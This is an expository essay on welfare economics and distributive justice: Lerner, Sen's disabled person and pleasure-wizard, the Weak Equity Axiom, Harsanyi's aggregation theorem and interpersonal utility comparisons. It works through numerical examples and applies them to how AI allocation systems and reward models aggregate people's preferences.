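The result depends on the planner's attitude to risk. In one of Stewart's examples, the planner has $100 to divide between two people, one with utility x and the other with √x, but doesn't know which is which. An even split gives a total utility of 57.07 in either case. Giving one person $99.75 and the other 25 cents gives 100.25 if the first person has utility x, and 10.24 if the second does. A planner who maximises the best possible expectation therefore prefers the uneven split, while one who maximises the worst prefers the even split. Stewart shows that maximising the worst expectation makes equal shares the only acceptable choice if the measure of social welfare is also strictly averse to inequality. Lerner's critics were therefore right that ignorance alone doesn't establish equality, but Little was wrong to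 claim that nothing follows from it.

In *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism*, Thistle (2007) weakens Lerner's assumptions in other ways and finds a trade-off between how much a planner must know about who has which function and how far it can measure and compare people's utilities.

### What happens when the planner learns

An AI system that learns about people may not stay ignorant for long. Lerner's reasoning then leads away from equal shares, without any change in the system's objective. Suppose it starts out thinking Ada and Ben are equally likely to have √x, with the other having ½√x, and then gathers evidence that it is Ben. If p is the probability that Ben has √x, the expected sum is

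(1 − ½p)√a + (½ + ½p)√b.

The best shares are in proportion to the squares of the two weights, as they were with Edgeworth's capacities.

| Probability that Ben has √x | Ada's best share | Ben's best share | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 10.61 |
| 0.75 | 33.8 | 66.2 | 10.75 |
| 0.90 | 25.1 | 74.9 | 10.98 |
| 1.00 | 20.0 | 80.0 | 11.18 |

Equal shares are best only in the first row. Even moderate evidence, enough to make the system 75% confident, moves about a third of Ada's share to Ben.

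As with the tutoring timetables, the pupils' choices between shares could not provide this evidence. Choices between gambles wouldn't help either, because ½√x is √x in a different unit, so both functions lead to the same choices. A system that learned only from such choices would always be in the same position as Lerner's planner. It would also need something it could treat as evidence of how much each pupil benefits, such as test results or what the pupils report about their own lives, and it would have to assume that these mean the same thing for both pupils.

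Once the system was certain, it would give Ada 20 units and Ben 80. Ada's utility would be 2.24 and Ben's 8.94, compared with 3.54 and 7.07 under equal shares. The system would give Ada fewer units because she gets less utility than Ben from the same number of units.

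## Sen's example of the disabled person and the pleasure-wizard

Sen thinks results like this count against the utilitarian rule. In an example from *On Economic Inequality* (1973), repeated in *Equality of What?* (1979), two people share a fixed income. Person A is disabled and gets half the utility that person B, a "pleasure-wizard", gets from any given income. The utilitarian rule gives A the smaller share. A is then worse off in two ways, with less income than B and less utility from any given income.

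Ada is the disabled person and Ben is the pleasure-wizard, with 100 units to share between them. Their utility functions are again ½√a for Ada and √b for Ben, but this time the planner knows from the start which function each person has.

| Split (Ada, Ben) | Ada's utility | Ben's utility | Sum | Aim it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 80) | 2.24 | 8.94 | 11.18 | Largest sum of utilities |
| (50, 50) | 3.54 | 7.07 | 10.61 | Equal incomes |
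| (80, 20) | 4.47 | 4.47 | 8.94 | Equal utilities, and the maximin rule |

Moving from equal incomes to the utilitarian split raises total utility by about 5% but lowers Ada's by 37%. Ben has twice Ada's utility with equal incomes and four times hers under the utilitarian split, so the rule widens the gap that the disability created.

When people share a utility function, the utilitarian rule produces equality. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", a case of "the marginal tail wagging the total dog". In the example, the two people's marginal utilities are equal at the 20/80 split, where one more unit would add about 0.056 to either person's utility, even though Ben is far better off.

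The coincidence also affects what it means to treat people equally. The philosopher Richard Hare argued that giving equal weight to everyone's equal interests leads to utilitarianism. Sen replies that this principle could mean either that equal gains count equally or that people's overall interests should be served equally well. Both readings lead to the same division if everyone is alike, so the choice between them matters only when people differ.

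A shared utility function can therefore hide which rule a developer has chosen. Suppose a developer tests an allocation system on simulated users who all have the same function. The system will give them equal shares whether it is designed to maximise total utility or to help the worst-off user. The developer will see the difference only when the system has to allocate to users like Ada.

### Different kinds of disadvantage

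Ada's disadvantage in Sen's example is one of several kinds that would leave her worse off than Ben whenever they had the same income. The utilitarian rule treats these kinds very differently.

| Ada's disadvantage | Ada's utility | Utilitarian split | Ada's and Ben's utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the utility from any income | ½√a | 20/80 | 2.24 and 8.94 |
| A fixed loss of 2 units of utility | √a − 2 | 50/50 | 5.07 and 7.07 |
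| A fixed cost of 20 units of income | √(a − 20) | 60/40 | 6.32 and 6.32 |
| Each unit of income does half as much | √(a/2) | 33/67 | 4.08 and 8.16 |

A fixed loss of utility might come from a pain that money can't relieve. The pain makes Ada's life worse without changing what another unit of income would add, so her marginal utility at any income is the same as Ben's. The utilitarian rule therefore gives them equal incomes and doesn't compensate her for the pain.

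A fixed cost might be a medicine that Ada has to buy for 20 units before she can spend anything on what Ben enjoys. If each gets 50 units, she has 30 left to spend freely and Ben has 50. She is then on a steeper part of the utility curve than Ben, so moving income to her raises total utility. The total is highest when Ada gets 60 units and Ben gets 40, which leaves each with 40 to spend freely. Here the utilitarian rule gives the disabled person more income and makes the two equally well off.

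This result depends on the size of the cost. Suppose the medicine costs 60 units, and Ada's utility is zero unless she has income left after paying for it. The best split that helps both people gives Ada 80 units and Ben 20, which leaves each with 20 to spend and produces a total utility of 8.94. Giving everything to Ben produces 10. With these functions, once the cost exceeds half the income available, the utilitarian rule gives Ada nothing.

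In the last row of the table, everything costs Ada twice as much, roughly as it might for a disabled person who needed a paid companion for every outing. Each extra unit is worth less to Ada because it buys only half as much, but worth more because she can buy less overall and so has more urgent uses for what she buys.

Which effect is stronger depends on how fast marginal utility falls. Suppose a person who can buy x units' worth of goods has marginal utility x^(−ρ), where a larger ρ (rho) means a faster fall. Doubling x cuts marginal utility by 29% if ρ is 0.5, by half if ρ is 1, and by three quarters if ρ is 2. Ada's a units buy only a/2 units' worth, so another unit of income adds ½ × (a/2)^(−ρ) to her utility. Another unit adds b^(−ρ) to Ben's. Setting these equal gives

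a/b = 2^(1 − 1/ρ).

| ρ | Ada's marginal utility at 50/50, as a multiple of Ben's | Utilitarian split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 33/67 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50/50 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 59/41 |

The first row uses the square-root function and the second uses Bernoulli's logarithm. With the logarithm, halving what each unit buys lowers utility by a fixed amount, because log(a/2) = log a − log 2. The curve that Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues applied to Ethiopian households has a ρ of 3, which would give Ada about 61 units. Making Ada and Ben equally well off would take a 67/33 split for any ρ. The utilitarian split gets closer to that as ρ grows but never reaches it.

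Anyone who builds a curve into an allocation system therefore also decides whether people in Ada's position receive more or less than others. The right curve can't be inferred from people's choices between larger and smaller incomes, because they prefer more income whatever ρ is. Comparing levels of well-being isn't enough to identify it either, because Ada is worse off than Ben at equal incomes in every row of the earlier table.

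Sen allowed for all this. By 1979 several people had discussed his example, and he clarified his claim. His objection concerns people who have both less total utility and less marginal utility, whether or not they are disabled. He didn't claim that people with less total utility always have less marginal utility. He agreed that if a disabled person would gain more than others from extra income when incomes were equal, the utilitarian rule would give that person more, but he pointed out that nothing guarantees this gain.

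He also explained that "utility" in the example describes something about the two people, such as how well off they are, and not how much their claims matter morally. Income raises the disabled person's utility, but it raises the pleasure-wizard's more.

Sen said that the objection assumes only that being worse off should count for something, not that a worse-off person's claim always outweighs the claim of someone who would gain more. The utilitarian rule gives being worse off no weight, except where it affects the size of a gain.

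### The Weak Equity Axiom

Sen's earlier writings did make the stronger assumption. He called it the Weak Equity Axiom, and in the version that Sen (1974) gave in *Rawls versus Bentham*, it applies to any two people i and j dividing a fixed income:

If person i is worse off than person j whenever they have the same income, then the best division gives i at least as much income as j.

The stricter 1973 version, in *On Economic Inequality*, required that i get more income than j. If Ada's utility is lower by the same amount at every income, for example, the utilitarian rule splits income equally, which satisfies the 1974 version but violates the 1973 one.

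Sen proved in 1974 that the utilitarian rule violates the axiom for some utility functions. His proof generalises the example of the disabled person. Let W(x) be person j's welfare from income x, with marginal welfare W′(x) that falls as x rises. Let person i's welfare from the same income be mW(x), where m is between 0 and 1. Person i is then always worse off at the same income, so the axiom says that i should get at least as much. But the total is highest where the two people's marginal welfares are equal:

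W′(xⱼ) = m × W′(xᵢ).

Because m is less than 1, W′(xⱼ) is smaller than W′(xᵢ). Marginal welfare falls as income rises, so j must have the larger income. This contradicts the axiom for every m below 1. For example, if m is 0.99, the utilitarian rule with square-root functions gives i about 49.5 units out of 100.

The proof also specifies that welfare is always positive. Without that condition, having "half the utility" could be an advantage, since half of −10 is −5. The phrase therefore makes sense only on a scale with a meaningful zero, which von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities don't have. But the objection to utilitarianism doesn't depend on the phrase, only on Ada being worse off than Ben at equal incomes and gaining less than he would from another unit of income.

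The maximin rule satisfies both versions of the axiom. So does any other rule that makes Ada and Ben equally well off, since Ada needs more income than Ben to reach the same utility. A rule that always equalises incomes satisfies the 1974 version without comparing anyone's welfare, but it takes no account of Ada's medicine.

Sen objected to the utilitarian rule because it ignores how well off people are, and to maximin because it ignores how much they gain or lose. Maximin never permits a small loss to the worst-off person, even when that loss would allow a large transfer from a rich person to someone only slightly better off than the worst-off. Sen thought a good rule should sometimes permit this. *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen* (Gilardone, 2011) describes Sen's axiom as a kind of compromise between Rawls and Bentham. Like maximin, the axiom compares how well off people are,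 but it sets only a minimum share for the worse-off person.

Even this partial requirement can be very demanding. Suppose Ada gets a hundredth of Ben's utility from any income. With equal incomes, her 50 units give her a utility of 0.07. If Ben had them instead, he would gain 2.93. The axiom still forbids moving any of her income to Ben, because it ignores how little she gains from it and how much he loses without it.

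The philosopher James Griffin criticised the axiom in his 1978 paper *Equality: On Sen's Equity Axiom*. Sen accepted the critique in 1979, calling it "telling" against the axiom in its exacting form, and said that rejecting utilitarianism doesn't require so strong an assumption.

A rule between the two extremes shows that he was right. If the planner adds up the square roots of people's utilities instead of the utilities themselves, a gain counts for more when it goes to somebody with low utility, but its size still matters. The table compares this rule with the utilitarian rule and the 1974 axiom.

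| Ada's utility function | Utilitarian rule | Sum of square roots of utilities | Weak Equity Axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½√a | Ada gets 20 | Ada gets 39 | Ada gets at least 50 |
| (1/100)√a | Ada gets 0.01 | Ada gets 4 | Ada gets at least 50 |

The intermediate rule violates the axiom in both rows, but it gives Ada nearly twice the utilitarian share when her disadvantage is moderate. Someone who finds a 20/80 split unfair can therefore reject the Weak Equity Axiom without accepting the utilitarian rule. But the square root is an arbitrary choice, and a planner would have to justify using it instead of a curve that favours the worse-off person more or less strongly.

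Matsuyama notes in *Equality of Capabilities and the Weak Equity Axiom* that economists often use the axiom in work on measuring inequality, and that John Roemer adopted it in his theory of distributive justice under the name "priority".

### Harsanyi on equally urgent needs

Harsanyi defended the utilitarian division as the fair one. Sen reports Harsanyi's claim that only utilitarianism avoids unfair discrimination between "one person's and another person's equally urgent human needs". How this applies to Ada and Ben depends on how we measure urgency. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) equates a greater need for a resource with the ability to get more utility from it.

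By this measure, when Ada and Ben have 50 units each, Ben's need for the next unit is twice as urgent as Ada's, because it would add 0.071 to his utility and 0.035 to hers. A planner who insists on equal incomes must refuse to transfer a unit from Ada to Ben, even though it would help him more than it would hurt her. Harsanyi would see this refusal as giving Ben's interests less weight just because he is better off.

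Harsanyi supported this view with examples aimed at Rawls. In one, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. Maximin favours the cancer patient, who is worse off. Harsanyi thought common sense agreed with utilitarianism that the drug should go to the patient it would restore to health.

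In another example, a society has spare resources that it can't divide. It can teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a consuming interest in it, or train a person with a severe intellectual disability, who might learn to tie their shoelaces and would get minor satisfaction from it. Again Harsanyi favoured the person who would gain more. He found it still more disturbing that maximin would fund a very expensive treatment that barely helped the worst-off person, even if many others had to give up higher education to pay for it.

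Rawls replied with Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means. He thought that if society puts one person's interests ahead of another's because doing so produces more utility, it treats the person who loses out as a means. Harsanyi considered this a forced reading of Kant. He argued that using people as means involves using their bodies or abilities, or arguably their property, to serve others. The patient who doesn't get the antibiotic had no prior right to it, and nobody is using that patient. Besides, if refusing someone a resource did treat them as a means, refusing a healthy patient a cure to give somebody else a few extra months would be a worse case of it.

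Harsanyi's answer to the Kantian argument is persuasive, and his examples are a serious problem for maximin. They are also a problem for the Weak Equity Axiom, if we extend it to goods that can't be divided and count the cancer patient as worse off with or without the drug. But they don't show that only the size of a gain matters. Suppose the antibiotic gives one patient forty more years and the other six months, and we use these numbers of years as their utilities. A planner who added up the square roots of utilities, which favors the worse-off more than adding up the utilities themselves, would compare 6.3 with 0.7 and still treat the first patient. The examples all involve a huge gain for one person and a tiny gain for another, so they can't distinguish the utilitarian rule from rules that give some extra weight to the worse-off. Ada's case can, because Ben gains only moderately more than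 she does.

Sen and Harsanyi also disagree about what makes a need urgent. Harsanyi defines a need's urgency as the amount of utility that meeting it would add. By that definition, only utilitarianism treats equally urgent needs equally. Sen disputes the definition, citing the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's argument in *Preference and Urgency* (1975) against identifying utility with urgency. He also argues that even if moral importance depends only on utility, it may depend on how much utility people already have as well as on how much they would gain. If it does, Ada's claim to a unit could be as urgent as Ben's even though he would gain twice as much from it.

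According to *Distributive Justice and Disability* (2007), a review of Mark Stein's book comparing utilitarianism with egalitarianism, theorists of distribution once left disabled people to special measures but now treat disability as a "litmus test" for their theories. Utilitarians can argue that they do better on this test than Sen's example suggests. Equal incomes would give Ada and Ben 50 units each, and Ada would have to pay for her medicine out of hers. The utilitarian rule gives her 60. If Ada instead gets a tenth of Ben's utility from any income, equalizing their utilities would require giving her 99 units and him 1, leaving each with a utility of about 1.

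On this defence, the utilitarian rule gives disabled people extra resources only when those resources do them more good than they would do others. A utilitarian can add that cases in which disabled people gain less are rarer than critics suppose, and that giving them fewer resources in those cases is not unfair. How rare the cases are is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between disabilities and between goods. But Sen denies the claim about fairness, and evidence about how often the cases occur cannot settle that disagreement.

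### Scaling utilities by moral importance

The planner could also remain a utilitarian and give Ada more income by measuring each person's utility in units chosen so that equal marginal utilities always have equal moral importance. If the planner thinks that a gain to Ada matters more because she is worse off, the planner records a larger "utility" for it.

Suppose the planner multiplies Ada's utility by a moral weight w before adding it to Ben's. The sum is then

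w × ½√a + √b.

With a weight of 1, the sum is highest at 20/80, as before. With a weight of 2, Ada's recorded function becomes √a, and the sum is highest when incomes are equal. With a weight of 4, it becomes 2√a, and the sum is highest at 80/20, where Ada and Ben are equally well off by the original measure. The planner maximises a sum each time, so each division is "utilitarian" on its own scale.

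Sen accepts that this is a natural approach for someone who thinks comparisons between people express only values, not facts. He thinks it meets little resistance mainly because "it says so little". Utilitarians have traditionally used utility to describe something, such as happiness. By that measure, at a 50/50 split, Ada gets less from another unit than Ben does. On the scale with a weight of 4, she gets twice as much as he does. The planner has built the favoured division into the numbers, so we can't argue for that division by showing that it maximises their sum.

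An AI developer could do the same thing without noticing. If the developer adjusts the weights on different users until a system's allocations look fair, the system will maximise a weighted total. The weights might be defensible, but only as judgements about fairness, not as measurements of how much anyone benefits.

Harsanyi had a more sophisticated argument for adding utilities, but Sen thought it had a related weakness. In 1955 Harsanyi proved that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if individual and social preferences all have von Neumann–Morgenstern representations and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. To arrive at society's preferences, he imagined a person judging each option as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society.

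In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, Sen first questions whether society's preferences must meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. He cites Peter Diamond's concern that a policy's ethical merits may depend on how fairly the allocation process treats people, as well as on its outcomes. He then grants the conditions and argues that the theorem still doesn't establish what utilitarians want.

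He makes the point with an imaginary conversation about two options, x and y, for a society of two people. One speaker gives each position two numbers. The first records how well off the speaker thinks a person in that position is. The second is a von Neumann–Morgenstern value, based on the gambles between positions that the speaker would accept.

| Position | How well off the person is | Von Neumann–Morgenstern value |
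|---|---|---|
| Person 1 in x | 2 | 4 |
| Person 2 in x | 5 | 7 |
| Total for x | 7 | 11 |
| Person 1 in y | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 in y | 10 | 10 |
| Total for y | 10 | 10 |

Option y has more total welfare, but the speaker recommends x, which is less unequal. On Saturdays the speaker ignores the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and says that the sum of welfare isn't what matters. On Sundays the speaker obeys the conditions and still prefers x, but this choice now maximises a sum, because the numbers in the second column add up to 11 for x and 10 for y.

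The two columns differ because the second reflects the speaker's dislike of inequality. The 7 means the speaker is indifferent between being person 2 in x for certain and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of being person 2 in y and a 30% chance of being person 1 in y. But the speaker thinks person 2 in x is only halfway between those two positions in welfare. Harsanyi's theorem is correct about the second column but implies nothing about the first. Sen concludes that nobody can settle whether to be a utilitarian by defining utilities so that "the only operation they are good for is addition".

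Harsanyi's defenders can question whether the first column measures anything definite. Everyone may agree that person 2 is better off in y than in x, and better off in x than person 1 is, yet there may be no fact about whether the right numbers are 10, 5 and 2 or 10, 7 and 4. Earlier utilitarians may not have settled on a precise scale for happiness or wellbeing. If so, the von Neumann–Morgenstern values are one legitimate way to make their idea exact.

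This reply weakens Sen's objection, but it also makes the utilitarian rule harder to use for working out how much a disabled person should get. If wellbeing has no definite scale until we consult somebody's attitudes to gambles between different people's lives, then whether Ada gets half as much wellbeing as Ben from a unit of income depends partly on those attitudes. Two planners who agreed on every fact about Ada's and Ben's lives could have different attitudes to these gambles, and so give Ada different shares, while both maximising total utility.

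## Comparing different people's levels and gains on one scale

In the tutoring example, rescaling Ben's utilities can change which timetable the utilitarian rule or the maximin rule picks without changing any choice Ben would make, including his choices between gambles. A planner therefore needs something besides people's preferences to make the unit comparisons that the utilitarian rule requires, or the level comparisons that maximin requires.

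### What each kind of comparison allows

Sen developed a general method for working out what a planner can do with each kind of comparison. The method is to list the changes to people's utility numbers that carry no information, and require that they leave the social ranking the same. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, used it to show which rules meet this requirement.

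| What the planner can compare between people | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rule that results |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A separate order-preserving change for each person | Dictatorship |
| Gains only | Adding a different constant for each person, and multiplying everyone's numbers by the same positive amount | Utilitarian rule |
| Levels only | The same order-preserving change for everyone | Leximin, a refinement of maximin |
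| Gains and levels | Adding the same constant for everyone, and multiplying everyone's numbers by the same positive amount | Either rule, or a mixture |

The top row is the impossibility theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow. As *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) states it, a planner who has only people's rankings of three or more options can't turn every possible set of rankings into one social ranking while meeting these conditions:

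- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: no single person's preferences always prevail.

A case with two pupils, Ada and Ben, shows why. Unanimity and independence together imply that society's ranking of two options can depend only on who prefers which, not on what the options are. So if society ever sides with Ada against Ben, it must side with her whenever they disagree, which makes her a dictator. Society can't treat every disagreement as a tie either. Suppose Ada ranks the options short, medium, long, and Ben ranks them long, short, medium. They disagree about how long compares with short and with medium, so long ties with both. Short must then tie with medium, but both pupils prefer short to medium.

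An AI developer can't escape Arrow's theorem just by measuring each user's preferences separately, however precisely. Suppose the planner uses gambles to find a von Neumann–Morgenstern function for each pupil. Independence limits the planner to two numbers per pupil when it ranks two options, and we can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order by moving the zero and stretching the unit. So the planner can still use only each pupil's ranking of the two options. d'Aspremont and Gevers credit this observation to Sen.

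Comparisons between people do provide an escape. If the planner can compare gains and must treat people alike regardless of their names, only the utilitarian rule is left. If it can compare only levels, two more conditions lead to leximin. One prevents people who are indifferent between all the options from affecting the ranking, and the other excludes the rule that always favours the best-off. Leximin works like maximin but breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off, then the third-worst-off, and so on. d'Aspremont and Gevers describe it as a dictatorship too, though the dictator is whoever occupies the lowest position that the choice affects, not a particular person.

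Some rules also require a meaningful zero, such as the compromise between Sen and the utilitarians that adds up the square roots of people's utilities. Adding ten to everyone's utility would leave all comparisons of gains and levels unchanged, but it could change which option that rule picks.

Harsanyi points out that anyone who accepts cardinal utility and can compare levels can also compare gains. In Sen's example, Ada's utility is ½√a and Ben's is √b, so she is as well off with 16 units as he is with 4, and as well off with 64 as he is with 16. Going from 16 units to 64 must therefore raise her utility as much as going from 4 to 16 raises his. This fixes the ratio between their units of utility, and their cardinal functions then determine every other comparison of gains. But if utility is only ordinal, a planner can compare levels without being able to compare gains.

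### Rough comparisons

If everyone had the same utility function, as in Harsanyi's remark about the concert ticket, a planner could compare people's levels just by knowing what each person has, and could read their gains off one curve. But a planner can compare people without assuming this, and rough comparisons can still be useful.

Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans, a question almost anyone can answer without a precise scale. Pivato (2010) explains in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that Sen represented such rough comparisons by a range of possible weights on people's utilities. One option is better than another if its weighted sum of utilities is larger for every choice of weights in the range.

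For example, suppose Ada and Ben both have the utility function √x, but the planner knows only that one unit of Ada's utility is worth between half and twice as much as one of Ben's. The planner can still rank a change that benefits one pupil and harms the other if the gain is more than twice the loss.

| Change in the split (Ada, Ben) | Ada's change | Ben's change | Is it better? |
|---|---|---|---|
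| (100, 0) to (80, 20) | −1.06 | +4.47 | Yes |
| (100, 0) to (50, 50) | −2.93 | +7.07 | Yes |
| (80, 20) to (50, 50) | −1.87 | +2.60 | Undecided |
| (80, 20) to (20, 80) | −4.47 | +4.47 | Undecided |

If we add the splits (20, 80) and (0, 100), there are ten pairs to rank. The planner can't rank any of them by unanimity, because the pupils always disagree. With the rough comparison, the planner can rank four, which is enough to rule out giving everything to either pupil. This holds even though the planner allows that Ada may get only half as much as Ben from any amount.

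Pivato argues that this much precision is enough for many public decisions, such as whether to spend money on disaster relief or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. Harsanyi likewise thinks that philosophers have exaggerated how hard it is to compare how much different people benefit from ordinary goods and suffer from ordinary calamities. He is less confident about cultural activities. If a group claims to greatly enjoy an obscure form of abstract art that he doesn't enjoy, he may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

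Pivato also argues that such comparisons are possible. Someone who remembers enjoying the piano less as a teenager is comparing two different minds, and so is someone deciding whether to have therapy that will change their personality. If people can compare themselves with their past and possible future selves, they can plausibly make some comparisons with others too. The argument is weaker for people with very different lives, because neither remembers living as the other does. Pivato suggests starting with comparisons between psychologically similar people and linking these into longer chains.

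Rough comparisons leave some pairs unranked. A human planner can accept that, but a reward model gives every output a number, so any two outputs are either ranked or exactly tied, and the model cannot leave the comparison undecided. A developer who has only rough comparisons must therefore add an assumption before training the model, even if only by picking a weight from the middle of the range.

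### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, researchers who want AI systems to follow people's combined preferences usually justify this with the theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. Applied to an AI system, it has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between gambles meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
2. The system's preferences between gambles meet them too.
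3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the system. If somebody prefers one and nobody prefers the other, the system prefers it as well.

It follows that the system must act as if it were maximising

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

where the u's are people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and the w's are positive weights that stay the same for every option.

It may seem surprising that such weak premises lead to a sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that shows where the sum comes from. To adapt it to the pupils, suppose there are enough tutors to give each of them up to ten hours. Let each pupil's utility be 0 with no tutoring and 1 with ten hours, and let the system's utility be 0 if neither gets any and 1 if both get ten. Now take a timetable that gives Ada a share worth a to her and Ben a share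 worth b to him, and compare two ways of tossing a coin:

- Together: on heads both pupils get their shares, and on tails neither gets anything.
- Apart: on heads only Ada gets her share, and on tails only Ben gets his.

Each pupil has an even chance of the same share either way, so both are indifferent. By the third premise, the system is indifferent too. Its expected utilities must therefore be equal, which means that

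U(both get their shares) = U(only Ada gets hers) + U(only Ben gets his).

The next step is to find the value of giving only Ada her share. Because that share is worth a to her, she would as soon have it as a gamble with probability a of ten hours and otherwise nothing. Ben gets nothing in either case, so he is indifferent, and the system must be as well. If the system assigns the value w_A to giving Ada ten hours and Ben none, then giving only Ada her share is worth w_A × a. The same reasoning gives w_B × b for Ben, so the timetable is worth

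w_A × a + w_B × b.

The proof shows only that the weights must be positive and, with these scales, add up to 1, so 0.9 and 0.1 satisfy the premises as well as 0.5 and 0.5 do. To choose between these pairs, the system has to judge whether ten hours for Ada and none for Ben is better or worse than the reverse, which is the comparison it could not make in the first place.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) show in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* that the scale used for each group's utilities can change which option has the larger total. Two equally large groups choose between a and b, and everyone's utility from b is 0. In one group, 90% of people get 1 from a and the rest get −1. In the other, 30% get 1 and 70% get −1. The groups' average utilities from a are 0.8 and −0.4, so a has the larger total. If we triple the second group's numbers, its average becomes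 −1.2, and b has the larger total. Everyone would make the same choices under either set of numbers, so we can't tell from their choices which set is right.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on training language models with feedback from people who disagree, uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify maximising the unweighted sum of users' utilities. It gets equal weights by also assuming that society treats users symmetrically. But that assumption doesn't determine the units in which each user's utility is measured. Mongin and Pivato point out in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that we can always make the weights equal by changing people's units. Equal weights therefore mean nothing until something else fixes the units.

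Harsanyi also defended equal weights with a thought experiment in which an observer chooses as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. The equal chances treat people equally, but the observer must still decide whether being Ada with a short answer is better than being Ben with a long one, and different observers may decide differently.

The theorem is also limited in practice because this proof assumes that any share for Ada can be combined with any share for Ben, which is impossible when everybody sees the same answer. Other proofs avoid this assumption, but the weights may then not be unique.

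The other limitation is that everyone must agree on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato explain that if two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, no system can generally satisfy all the premises. A well-informed AI could use its own probabilities and ask what people would want if they shared them. The theorem would then apply, but the system could override a choice that everyone makes based on their actual beliefs.

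Slightly weakening the unanimity premise still leaves the question of weights. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a decision-maker who nearly satisfies the premise has preferences close to a weighted sum.

### What the weights and utilities mean

Sen's imaginary speaker, who gave each position one number for welfare and another for gambles, showed that a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities need not be a sum of welfare. The economist John Weymark developed this objection in a survey of the debate in 1991. Mongin and Pivato explain the technical point behind it. If someone prefers an even gamble between $1,000 and nothing to a certain $500, then their von Neumann–Morgenstern function satisfies

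U(1000) − U(500) > U(500) − U(0).

This inequality only restates the person's preference for the gamble. It doesn't show that the second $500 would satisfy them more than the first. If the utilities are all positive, taking the square root of every gamble's utility would preserve the person's ranking and could reverse the inequality. For example, if nothing, $500 and $1,000 have utilities of 1, 2 and 3.1, the square roots are 1, 1.41 and 1.76, so the second $500 adds less than the first. Unlike its square root, the original function makes a gamble's utility equal the average utility of its prizes. That is mathematically convenient, but it doesn't prove that the function measures satisfaction.

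Mongin and Pivato add that some critics go too far, because the theorem leaves open whether these utilities measure welfare. Caradonna and Raines partly defend Harsanyi by showing that his choice of utility function is less arbitrary than it looks. They prove that if people's preferences between gambles are varied enough, the only utility functions that can have a common unit are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, their logarithms measured from a shared reference point, and a family of functions in between.

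Their result still leaves a choice between adding utilities and adding their logarithms, and Ada's share depends on it. Adding logarithms ranks options the same way as multiplying utilities, a rule economists call Nash welfare. In Sen's example, the product ½√a × √b is largest at a 50/50 split, because the ½ multiplies every option's score equally. The utilitarian rule, which adds the original utilities, gives Ada only 20.

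The philosopher John Broome takes a different view of the weights. He argues that when we judge that a benefit to Ada counts for more than a benefit to Ben, we are also determining that it is the greater benefit, so the planner doesn't have to measure benefits before weighing them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe how philosophers disagree about whether the theorem depends on comparisons between people or can provide them. Broome thinks the theorem presupposes these comparisons, Richard Jeffrey thought we could derive them from a social ranking we judge to be fair, and Jacob Nebel argues that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies them.

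Broome's view makes the weights easier to understand, but it gives the planner fewer ways to justify a split. If a planner thinks 50/50 is the best split between Ada and Ben, it must also think that one more unit would benefit them equally at that point. It can't say, as Sen does, that Ben would gain more but that Ada's claim is stronger because she is worse off. An AI developer therefore can't discover the weights from any amount of data about users. Somebody has to make an ethical judgement, which other people can dispute.

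### Equality and aversion to risk

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want after reflection. The essay argues that such an AI should put everyone's utilities on a common scale and add them, because any other method could lead it to a choice that is bad for everyone. It also claims that equality is good "only because we are risk averse", and that individual utility functions already account for risk aversion, so an AI that gave equality any further weight would be counting it twice.

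The claim fails if it refers to people's ordinary aversion to financial risk. Suppose Ada is averse to risk and has utility √(a/100), while Ben is indifferent to it and has utility b/100. Both functions run from 0 to 1 as a pupil's share rises from 0 to 100. The sum of their utilities is highest when Ada gets 25 units and Ben gets 75. Ada's aversion to risk leaves her with half of an equal share, because each unit beyond 25 would add less to her utility than to Ben's.

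Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend a better version of the claim. They interpret the theorem as being about what is good for people, and assume that levels of wellbeing can be compared between people and that it doesn't matter who has which level. Suppose two people each have 5 units of wellbeing in one outcome, and have 10 and 0 in another. If utility equals wellbeing, both outcomes have a total utility of 10. If utility is the square root of wellbeing, the equal outcome is better, with a total of 4.47 rather than 3.16. The square root function also makes 5 units for certain better for one person than an even chance of 10 or 0. The same utility function therefore determines both the right attitude to risk and the right attitude to inequality.

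Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that this version requires everyone to have essentially the same function from wellbeing to utility, so the right attitude to risk must be the same for everybody. They call this incredible, meaning not believable. The argument for adding utilities thus brings back a shared utility function. This is a strong claim, though it can allow for Ada's disability because it doesn't say that people get the same wellbeing from the same income.

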